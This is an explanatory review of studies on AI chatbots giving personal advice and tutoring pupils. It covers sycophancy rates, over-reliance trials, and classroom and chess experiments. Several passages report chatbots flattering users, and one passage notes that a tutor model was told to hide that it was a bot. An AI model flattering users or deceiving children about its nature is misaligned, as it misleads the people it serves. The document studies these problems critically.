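Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 37,657 conversations from March and April in which people asked for personal advice. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude would push back, keep its position when challenged, praise ideas only as much as they deserved, and speak frankly. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

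The relationship figure is the more worrying of the two high ones, because Claude hears only one side of the story and its answer can affect someone who isn't in the conversation. The spirituality figure is harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious how much a chatbot should argue with someone's faith.

Anthropic then added training data for relationship guidance and ran a stress test. It gave a newer model real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and graded what the model wrote next. This is harder than starting a new conversation because the model has to change course partway through. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and Anthropic found that the improvement carried over to other subjects. Newer Claude models have since replaced both.

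Halving the rate is progress, and a single average score would not have shown which subjects needed work. But the company chose the conversations, trained the model and graded the results itself. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits of a model's behaviour before release, which would add an outside check. Given what Williams and colleagues found, those audits should vary the users' personal histories as well as the questions.

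In its first account, OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities and more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. This could help someone who wants blunt criticism, but the people most at risk from flattery may choose the most flattering version.

### When warmth and agreement are right

A good adviser should agree when the user is right. If James says he plans to pay off his credit card before investing, the best answer is to tell him the plan is sensible. Somebody who has just lost a parent may need comfort first and advice later. A developer who simply trained a chatbot to agree less would make both answers worse.

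*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reducing sycophancy doesn't automatically improve a chatbot. The study took 50 Reddit posts by people struggling with self-discipline and collected replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and other Reddit users. Teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice then rated the replies without being told who wrote them. They rated GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic, but GPT-4o did better on every other measure, including warmth and whether the raters would ask the same source again. Both models beat the top-rated Reddit comments.

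That fits the sycophancy scores in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, which lists 5.2 for GPT-5's main version and 14.5 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 flattered people less, yet experienced advisers still preferred GPT-4o's advice. Their preference is also a form of approval, so it could have some of the same weaknesses as a thumbs-up. But their ratings are more credible than those of the people being praised, because the advisers were judging advice to strangers and had no personal reason to enjoy the praise.

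Warmth can also be separated from agreement. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the verdict in the reply affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a friendly, human-sounding style had no significant effect. A chatbot could therefore tell James kindly that the food stall is a bad idea.

How much a chatbot should agree with its users depends partly on its role. Meng (2026) questioned the method and interpretation of the study by Cheng and colleagues in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their published response, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that no single human standard fits every use. People expect different things from an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. The study compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in the conflict. That standard is fair for someone who wants an outside opinion but less fair for someone who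 wants a friend's support.

Developers could test whether a chatbot's agreement is justified by giving it the same dispute twice, once as told by each person. If it tells both people they did nothing wrong, it is probably flattering at least one of them. If it blames whoever is asking, it may only have learned to disagree. If it reaches the same view of the dispute both times, its answer is more likely to be based on what happened.

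## Trials of daily personal advice from AI

Advice, whether flattering or wise, has little effect if the user ignores it. Since 2025, researchers have run trials in which people discuss their own lives with a chatbot, and have followed the participants for days or weeks. Many participants say they acted on the advice, but there is little evidence so far that it made them better off.

### How many people act on the advice

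*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 adults for the British government's AI Security Institute. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included the person's background and questionnaire answers. A control group talked to the chatbot about hobbies.

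Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot made suggestions without being instructed to give advice. Discussing a personal problem therefore added about 16 percentage points to an already high rate.

A yes to this question could mean many things. Someone the chatbot told to exercise more could honestly say yes after one walk, and so could someone who had already planned to join a gym. The researchers also note that people may misremember what they did or give the answer that makes them look good.

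Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the plausible increase ranges from almost zero to eight percentage points. The chatbot made suggestions about equally often with and without the details, so the details probably made its advice more relevant or more appealing.

More than 60% of participants said they had followed the AI's advice even when their problem was very serious or the advice was high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people did not become more cautious as the stakes rose. But the trial can't show whether participants would have rejected dangerous advice, because a second AI model checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Only 22 of the 2,302 people would otherwise have received a potentially harmful reply. Nearly everyone was therefore deciding whether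 to follow reasonable advice, such as seeing a doctor, and people with serious problems have good reason to follow it.

### Whether the advice helps

The same trial combined health and mood questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the 20-minute conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. This isn't surprising, since talking about a problem is less enjoyable than talking about a hobby. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference. At that point, people whose chatbot had their personal details scored slightly higher than those whose chatbot did not, but no higher than the hobby group.

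People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, whether the advice was about a personal problem or a hobby. Following advice about a personal problem therefore brought no special benefit. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not detect any benefit or harm that both kinds of conversation shared. A measure of general well-being can also miss specific benefits. For example, somebody who got good advice on asking for a raise might earn more without being noticeably happier three weeks later.

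In a study by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and chose how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone.

People rated the AI's advice much more highly than the human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations for quality. Average pledges were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Good ratings are therefore weak evidence that advice changed what people did.

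The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. The reported statistics imply that AI advice could have lowered donations by about £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice. The human advisers were strangers who wrote only 65 words on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about advice from a friend.

The effect may have been small partly because the chatbot adapted to what each person already wanted. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested an amount to participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

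### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues tested personalisation more directly in the *Tailored to you* trial, published in September 2026. They all work at Google DeepMind, which builds such models and so has an interest in the results. They registered their main questions and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable findings.

The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three versions:

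- **No personalisation:** the chatbot started afresh every day.
- **Memory:** from the second day, it received a summary of the earlier conversations.
- **Survey:** it received a description of the person drawn from a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work and recent life events.

The researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran in the preregistered results but not in the exploratory ones, so some of the exploratory effects may be due to chance.

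| Outcome | Type of result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Preregistered | Rose by 0.19 SD a session, with no difference between groups |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Preregistered | No detectable difference between groups |
| Regret about sharing information | Preregistered | No detectable difference between groups |
| Comfort asking people for advice | Preregistered | Fell with no personalisation and with memory, but held up for friends and experts in the survey group |
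| Perceived competence and usefulness | Exploratory | Rose by 0.15 and 0.12 SD a session, with no difference between groups |
| Willingness to act on the advice | Exploratory | Started lower in both personalised groups, then rose in all three |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | Exploratory | 0.17 SD higher with memory than with no personalisation |
| Personal information shared in the chat | Exploratory | Rose in every group, and faster with memory |

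Repeated use mattered more than personalisation to how close participants felt to the chatbot. Participants rated this closeness by choosing one of seven pictures that showed them and the chatbot as separate or overlapping to different degrees. Over the five days, the average rose by just over half a picture in every group. Some of that rise may come from who stayed in the trial, because the researchers excluded the people who did not finish, about one in ten. If those people liked the chatbot least, the results would overstate participants' enthusiasm.

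After each session, participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether they would act on that day's advice. On the first day, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the group without personalisation, and the survey group 0.39 points lower. The researchers suggest that people disliked a chatbot that seemed to know them before they had got used to it. That can't explain the memory group's lower score, because its chatbot had no memories yet on the first day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that both personalised versions had different instructions from the ordinary one, which may be the cause. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had shrunk by about half.

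These results seem to conflict with the British trial, in which personal details made people more likely to follow advice. Akbulut and colleagues asked people what they intended to do minutes after the conversation, while Luettgau and colleagues asked what they remembered doing weeks later. The two studies also gave their chatbots different instructions. Personalisation seems to have a small effect on whether people follow advice, and it may make them more or less likely to do so depending on how the developer personalises the chatbot.

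### Memory over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effect of memory over a longer period. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and switched on the chatbot's memory for a randomly chosen half.

People noticed the memory, rating the AI 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations when memory was on and 33 when it was off. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It did shift their view of the chatbot slightly from tool towards friend, by three points out of 100.

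The subject of the conversations mattered more. Half of the participants discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the other half debated British policy. The first group scored 8.6 points higher on a 100-point scale of reliance, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Yet the first group finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group (by 0.06 SD). They were neither better nor worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

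Kirk and colleagues also adjusted the model's internal activity so that it encouraged a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The versions that encouraged one more strongly made people sadder when each week's conversations ended, by six points out of 100. They also made people slightly more reliant on the chatbot, but no healthier. A chatbot's manner can therefore affect attachment more than its memory does.

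### Whether chatbots replace human advisers

Before and after the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, or a chatbot. People in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking other people. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking any human source.

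The survey group was a partial exception, since its members stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts for advice as before. The difference from the group without personalisation was statistically significant for experts but just short of significance for friends. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that remembers past conversations feels more like a person than one working from a questionnaire, and so replaces people more easily. But comfort also fell in the group whose chatbot remembered nothing, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

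The trial can't show that the chatbot caused the fall, because every group used one. Spending five days on old hurts and difficult conversations might itself make people warier of asking others for help. A group that wrote about the same topics in a private diary would have helped separate the two explanations.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal topics every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. A fourth group had no chatbot.

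People usually preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the agreeable chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but did not spend less time with other people. People in both groups felt increasingly understood by the chatbots, even though the chatbots kept no memory between sessions.

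Because both groups used a chatbot equally often, these comparisons isolate the effect of sycophancy but don't show how much chatbot use itself changes whom people ask. Another experiment in the same paper suggests how replacement could begin. In it, 592 people named someone they would normally consult about a problem, then discussed the problem with a chatbot. Those who got the agreeable version expected that making that person understand would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 SD), and they don't show whether people went on to have the conversation.

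People can lose something when a chatbot replaces a human adviser. A friend may know the other person in a dispute and be willing to say that the user is wrong, and asking for help is part of how people stay close. But some people have nobody to ask, or are too ashamed to ask anyone they know, and for them a chatbot is an extra adviser rather than a replacement. An average across all participants can hide both effects, so future trials should count how many people each participant consults and report results separately for those who consulted few people at the start.

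### Testing over-reliance with a paperclip

Akbulut and colleagues ended their five-day trial with a test of over-reliance that was unrelated to relationships. They asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and promised them 10 cents for each physically possible use and another $2 if every use on the list was possible.

Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router. The researchers classed the other ten as impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. Copying all 20 would earn $1, while copying only the ten plausible ones would earn $3. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions in each person's final list.

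The memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation, and the survey group 0.17 more, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The memory group also accepted about half a plausible suggestion more, which is the 0.17 SD effect in the table. These results are too uncertain to show that memory made people more open to plausible suggestions without making them more gullible. The 95% interval for the effect of memory on impossible suggestions runs from about −0.3 to +0.5, so a rise as large as the one for plausible suggestions remains possible.

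The task is also a weak measure of over-reliance on personal advice. The researchers wrote one list of suggestions in advance for everyone, so the suggestions did not depend on what the chatbot knew about each person. A bored participant might copy "slicing loaves of bread" to finish quickly, yet think hard before leaving a partner on a chatbot's advice. Some of the supposedly impossible uses also work. A magnetised steel paperclip can replace a compass needle, so a person who copied that suggestion might have known it was possible.

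### Telling good reliance from over-reliance

Following good advice is usually sensible, so the share of people who follow advice can't by itself show over-reliance. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and in each group 80 people receive good advice and 20 receive bad advice.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |
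| Group B | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 |

Both groups follow 76% of the advice, about the same share as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial. Group A is good at recognising bad advice, while Group B follows most of the bad advice and ignores a quarter of the good. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure how well people tell good advice from bad. Kirk and colleagues' reliance scale has the same limitation, because acting on the AI's advice raises a person's score whether the advice was good or bad.

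Kirk and colleagues also looked for early signs of dependency by comparing how much people liked the chatbot with how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. In 23% of participants, sadness grew while liking fell. This was more common with the relationship-seeking versions, which produced about one extra case for every 23 people. The measure detects unhealthy attachment better than counting how often people followed advice, but it doesn't show whether anyone made worse decisions.

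The quality of personal advice is hard to judge. Cheng and colleagues note in *LLMs as Oracles* that questions such as whether to leave a job have no agreed right answer, that chat records often don't show what the user did next, and that the consequences may appear only much later. They therefore study what people ask for. A user who asks a chatbot "Should I quit?" hands it the decision, while one who asks for a good place to start still makes the decision themselves.

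In one part of the study, 52 people donated 140,000 of their prompts. Among their subjective personal questions, the share that asked the AI for a judgement or decision had grown over time. Participants had underestimated how often they did this, and many were unhappy when they saw the figures. This is useful evidence that people are handing over more judgement than they mean to, although someone can ask for a decision and then ignore it.

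A better trial would need to follow the decision from start to finish. A hypothetical user, Nadia, might be wondering whether to confront her brother about an unpaid loan. The researchers would first record what she planned to do, so they could tell whether the advice changed her mind. Like Maier and colleagues, they would also assign some participants to a human adviser and others to no adviser.

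Next, they would need to judge the advice separately from her reaction to it. Kumar and colleagues did this with blinded raters, who ranked replies by likely long-term benefit and overall effectiveness. Nadia's raters should also see her circumstances and her brother's side of the story, if he agrees. Advice to demand the money at once might look sensible to raters who don't know that he has just lost his job.

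The trial would also need to include some bad advice, because participants can't show good judgement if all the advice is sound. Giving people harmful advice about serious problems would be unethical, but if participants consented to occasional flawed suggestions, the chatbot could propose a clumsy opening line or an inconvenient time to talk. If Nadia accepted these as readily as the good suggestions, that would be evidence of over-reliance.

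Finally, the researchers would record what she did and ask both siblings months later how it had turned out. They would then give her a new dilemma to handle without the chatbot. If she handled it worse than similar people who had never used a chatbot, she would have become too dependent on the chatbot, even if all its advice had been good.

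## AI tutors in classrooms and chess clubs

Pupils sit exams without a chatbot, so schools already run the last step of Nadia's imagined trial. Exam questions have right answers, so researchers can measure learning more precisely than the quality of a personal decision. Some AI tutors raised pupils' marks during practice but lowered them in the exam, while students learned more from others than from a good class.

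### One algebra question and two tutors

Suppose Sam, a 14-year-old, has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. He multiplies only the x by 3, writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, and gets 9. The right answer is 17, because the 3 also multiplies the 4.

| | Tutor that solves the problem | Tutor that gives hints |
|---|---|---|
| Response to Sam's mistake | Shows the full working: 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, so x = 17 | Asks what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies |
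| What Sam does | Copies 17 | Looks at the bracket again, finds the mistake and reworks the problem |
| Practice mark | Full marks in under a minute | Full marks after several minutes, or none if he gives up |
| Exam question: 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8 | Probably makes the same mistake and writes 5 | More likely to write 9 |

Sam can get the same practice mark from either tutor, but only the hint makes him find the mistake himself. Education researchers call this effort productive struggle, meaning work on a problem that is hard for the learner but within reach. Sam can also learn from a worked solution if he stops to ask where the 12 came from, but nothing makes him do so.

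### The Turkish school trial

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested both kinds of tutor on nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on their own, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without notes or laptops.

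The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups. One practised with only textbooks and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a guarded version, which was given teachers' correct solutions and pupils' common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. The results in this table come from the trial's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and are adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

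| Group | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guarded tutor by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The gap was 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.19 standard deviations. This is a small effect by the usual standard, but it came from only a few hours of practice.

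Pupils with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

The plain chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the harm. Bastani and colleagues compared problems and found that its reasoning errors, the most common kind, sharply lowered practice scores but did not detectably worsen the harm in the exam. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that they mainly used the chatbot to avoid the work. Today's models rarely get school algebra wrong, so copying from them would produce better practice marks but probably no more learning.

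The guarded tutor prevented most of the harm, but it did not teach pupils more than a textbook did, although a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have expected a great success. The plausible range for the difference is fairly narrow, from about three marks worse to two marks better.

### A help button in chess training

The Turkish pupils had only four sessions, while Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed learners for 12 weeks in chess, which computers have played better than people for decades. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, their 216 participants belonged to chess clubs, had trained for at least a year, and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

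All the players practised against a computer opponent matched to their level. At critical moments, the software alerted them that a very good move was available, without revealing it, and explained the move after they had played. Half the players could also press a button at any time to see the best move. According to the study's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, this button was the only difference between the groups.

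Chess players who had a button for requesting AI help improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers. Asking for help hurt learning when the position was hard but manageable for that player, and made little difference when it was trivial or hopeless.

Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that alone would cut a 64% gain to about 49%. On this rough calculation, less practice explains less than half of the gap, and the rest comes from learning less in each game.

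The players understood the drawback of relying on the button. One told the researchers that it would not help in games against people, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Yet requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. More motivated players lost less from having the button, but stronger players lost no less than weaker ones. The gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after training ended.

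Glessmer points out that both groups improved more than club members who did not take part. Those members had not been assigned at random and may have been less keen, so this comparison is weaker evidence. The button made the training less effective, but the comparison suggests that training with too much help can still be better than not training at all.

### Whether people give up sooner

Learners who get used to instant answers may also stop trying without them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 adults. In two of them, some participants solved fraction problems with access to OpenAI's GPT-5. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and set three more problems, which participants could skip.

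In the first experiment, people who lost access to the AI solved 57% of the final problems, while people who never had it solved 73%. Those who lost access also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%. However, the comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants could use the AI to pass that test. This removed 41 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it.

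A second, larger experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in solved problems narrowed but remained statistically significant (71% against 77%). The gap in skipping also narrowed (10% against 7%) and could easily be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, had results in the same direction. The evidence that people did worse without the AI is stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner.

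Pay may also have affected the results. Participants received a flat fee of about $3 whether or not their answers were right, so they may have tried less hard than a pupil who needs the marks. Glessmer objects that people who take online studies for money have little reason to struggle with fractions once they lose an easier method, and doubts that the effect would last outside the study.

### Trials in which AI helped

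Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and his colleagues compared an AI tutor with a strong alternative, an active-learning class in which students spend much of the time working on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The 194 students took one lesson in class and another with the tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, as measured by tests straight after each lesson, and usually took less time.

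The tutor was carefully guarded, with instructions to keep replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try before seeing an answer, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. The result fits the Turkish finding that guards prevent harm, and goes further because this tutor clearly taught more than the alternative. But the trial did not test whether the students still knew the material weeks later, and Harvard students may need less pushing than most.

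A German trial is harder to reconcile with the chess study. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook. Some had only the text, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read for ten minutes before they could use it. Everyone then took the same test without help and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

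The researchers had predicted that reading first would work better. Instead, students with unrestricted access beat those with restricted access by 0.21 standard deviations and those with only the textbook by 0.34. Restricted access was not significantly better than the textbook alone.

Students with unrestricted access asked a little at first and more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor appeared, which the researchers think interrupted their reading. But the restricted group had the tutor for 15 minutes and the other group had it for 25, so the difference could simply come from the amount of help rather than its timing. The gap of 0.21 SD between the groups also falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.066) and is less certain than the comparison with the textbook.

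In the United States, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested ordinary chatbots without safeguards. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, a gain of only a third of a question on a five-question test. About three-quarters of the gain remained a week later.

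The AI did not noticeably improve the essays that students wrote with it. But a week later, when everyone wrote without help, those who had used AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. In the first session, they had spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The benefit seemed to depend on how they used the chatbot. Students who mostly asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had it draft their text wrote better essays at the time but lost that advantage when they wrote without it.

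### What might reconcile the results

Four of these trials compared open access to AI with no AI, so their results are comparable. The row for Liu and colleagues shows results from their second experiment.

| Trial | What learners did | What earned marks or money | Effect on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Solved practice problems | Practice and exam | −0.19 SD |
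| Liu and colleagues | Solved practice problems | Nothing beyond a flat fee | −0.19 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | Read a textbook | Correct test answers | +0.34 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Read and wrote an essay | Performance | +0.27 SD |

The timing of the test cannot explain the split, because all four effects come from tests in the same session as the study period. Age also explains little, since the Turkish pupils were teenagers and Liu and colleagues found the same loss in adults.

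The type of task is a more likely explanation. Students who copy the answer to a practice problem skip the exercise that was supposed to teach them the method. A textbook chapter has no answer to copy, so a student who asks the chatbot about it usually has the material explained. In the essay trial, the students whose gains faded were the ones who copied.

Incentives could explain the split equally well. The Turkish pupils earned part of their grade from practice, so they could gain marks by copying answers, and the adults solving fractions earned nothing by learning. The German students earned money only for what they could remember without the tutor. Because the trials differed in both task and incentives, they cannot show which mattered more. A school could test this by giving all pupils the same problems and chatbot, but counting practice towards the grade in only half of the classes.

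A result from Liu and colleagues' second experiment also fits the pattern. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who had it but never used it did best, at 89%, so the more capable or determined may simply have asked for less help.

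None of these explanations is well established. A 2026 review of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference by type of task, length of study or version of the model. Its estimates were slightly higher for problem-solving than for acquiring knowledge, the opposite of what the four trials suggest.

Who benefits most also differed between trials. In Germany, weaker students gained most, as did those who said they rarely put work off. In the essay trial, students with better grades tended to gain more. A tutor could therefore narrow or widen the gap between pupils, and the average gain would not show which.

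### Homework outside the experiments

Most pupils use AI at home, where nobody assigns them a particular version. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of this use in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving points and lines on the screen.

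From ChatGPT's release to late 2025, the time students spent on word problems fell by 27% in college and 31% in high school, relative to graph problems. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds. The difference disappeared when college students took placement tests under supervision, so faster reading does not explain the decline.

Learning seems to have suffered too. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by an estimated 25% relative to graph problems, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. If students previously got 80% right, as FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports, a 25% fall would take the odds from 4:1 to 3:1, or 75% right. FutureEd puts the later figure at about 60%, a much larger fall than the researchers estimate.

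The researchers could not see whether anyone used AI. Still, any other cause would have to affect word problems but not graph problems, start around ChatGPT's release, and stop when a supervisor was watching.

A Chinese study suggests that AI's harm to learning can take a long time to appear in full. David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed 26,811 pupils for 30 months, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*. Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their monthly closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that entrance exam scores also fell, by 18% to 24%, though the full drop took about two years.

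The falls are similar in size to the 17% loss in the Turkish exam, but they deserve more caution because the pupils reported their own start dates and were not assigned to start using AI. Pupils who were already losing interest in school might have turned to AI for that reason, and their scores would then have fallen anyway. But if even part of the slow decline in entrance exam scores is due to AI, one-afternoon trials cannot measure the full harm.

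### A tutor whose every message a teacher checks

In the trials described so far, nobody checked the chatbot's messages before learners read them. Google and the education company Eedi added human review in a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025). Both companies have an interest in the outcome.

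When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the software either showed a pre-written hint or opened a chat with a tutor. In half of the chats, chosen at random, a qualified teacher wrote the messages. In the rest, an AI model called LearnLM drafted each message, and a teacher approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

The teachers approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and in another 2% they changed only a character or two, usually to delete an emoji. They changed 926 drafts in all, about two per chat. The reasons were mostly about the child and not the maths:

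- **Pace (44% of changes):** LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and some lost patience.
- **Clarity (34%):** the draft was confusing or did not fit the question.
- **Tone (20%):** the draft sounded false, or ignored that the teacher had helped this pupil before.

The teachers found five factual errors and no harmful messages. In one error, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the teacher changed it to 3. Another draft contained a stray phrase in Chinese. Five is a minimum, because the later audit covered only messages that teachers had changed, so it would have missed any mistake a teacher had approved.

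Pupils did well with the reviewed AI.

| Kind of help | Corrected the mistake on the next try | Got the first question of the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Teacher alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with teacher review | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils tutored by LearnLM with review did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic than pupils tutored by a teacher alone, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM with review was therefore probably at least as good as a teacher alone, and it was clearly better than a written hint. Pupils took the next topic on the same day, so the trial did not measure whether they remembered the maths in September.

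It also cannot show how much the review contributed to this success, because no pupils used LearnLM without it. There were only five known errors in roughly 450 chats, so correcting errors would probably not have changed the results much on its own. Teachers' changes of pace might have mattered more, because they made almost one per chat and pupils who get annoyed and give up don't learn even when the messages are correct.

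### What the review costs

After the trial, six teachers tutored while six others played pupils, opening a new chat every minute until the tutor could no longer cope. Chats took longer with LearnLM, 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, but a teacher could manage 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. That works out to 41 chats an hour with LearnLM, compared with 35 without it.

With teachers' time priced at £35.29 an hour, a chat cost 86p when a teacher reviewed LearnLM's messages and nearly £1 when the teacher tutored without it. The model accounted for less than half a penny of the 86p, so review is far more expensive than using the AI alone. At one known factual error in about 90 chats, schools would be paying for nearly £80 of teachers' time per error caught.

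A million chats a week would need about 24,000 hours of review, or roughly 700 teachers working 35 hours each. A rich country could afford that. However, this small simulation assumed that pupils arrived at a steady rate and teachers never tired. Reviewing only some messages would cost less. Since pace was the most common problem, the software could call a teacher when a pupil's replies became short or irritated.

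Review by a teacher also made the tutor more honest. LearnLM's instructions were to hide that it was a bot and to remind rude pupils that they were talking to a real person. Pupils knew that their tutors might use AI, and a teacher reviewed every message. Without the teacher, the same instructions would have made the software lie to children about whether they were talking to a person.

A human tutor can also lead the conversation and use AI for ideas. In a trial of Tutor CoPilot, described in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, the tool gave human tutors three suggested replies, which they could choose from, edit or ignore. Among 1,000 primary school pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain reached nine points with weaker or less experienced tutors. These tutors needed the most help, but they would probably also be the least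 able to spot a bad suggestion.

### Tutors that adapt to each pupil

Any chatbot responds to what a pupil types, but an adaptive tutor also uses a record of the pupil's work to decide what to teach next or how. LearnLM did this a little, using the pupil's school year, the misunderstanding behind the wrong answer, and a predicted score. If the predicted score was low, LearnLM was also instructed to use brief, simple language. But every chat with LearnLM had this information, so the trial could not show whether the information helped.

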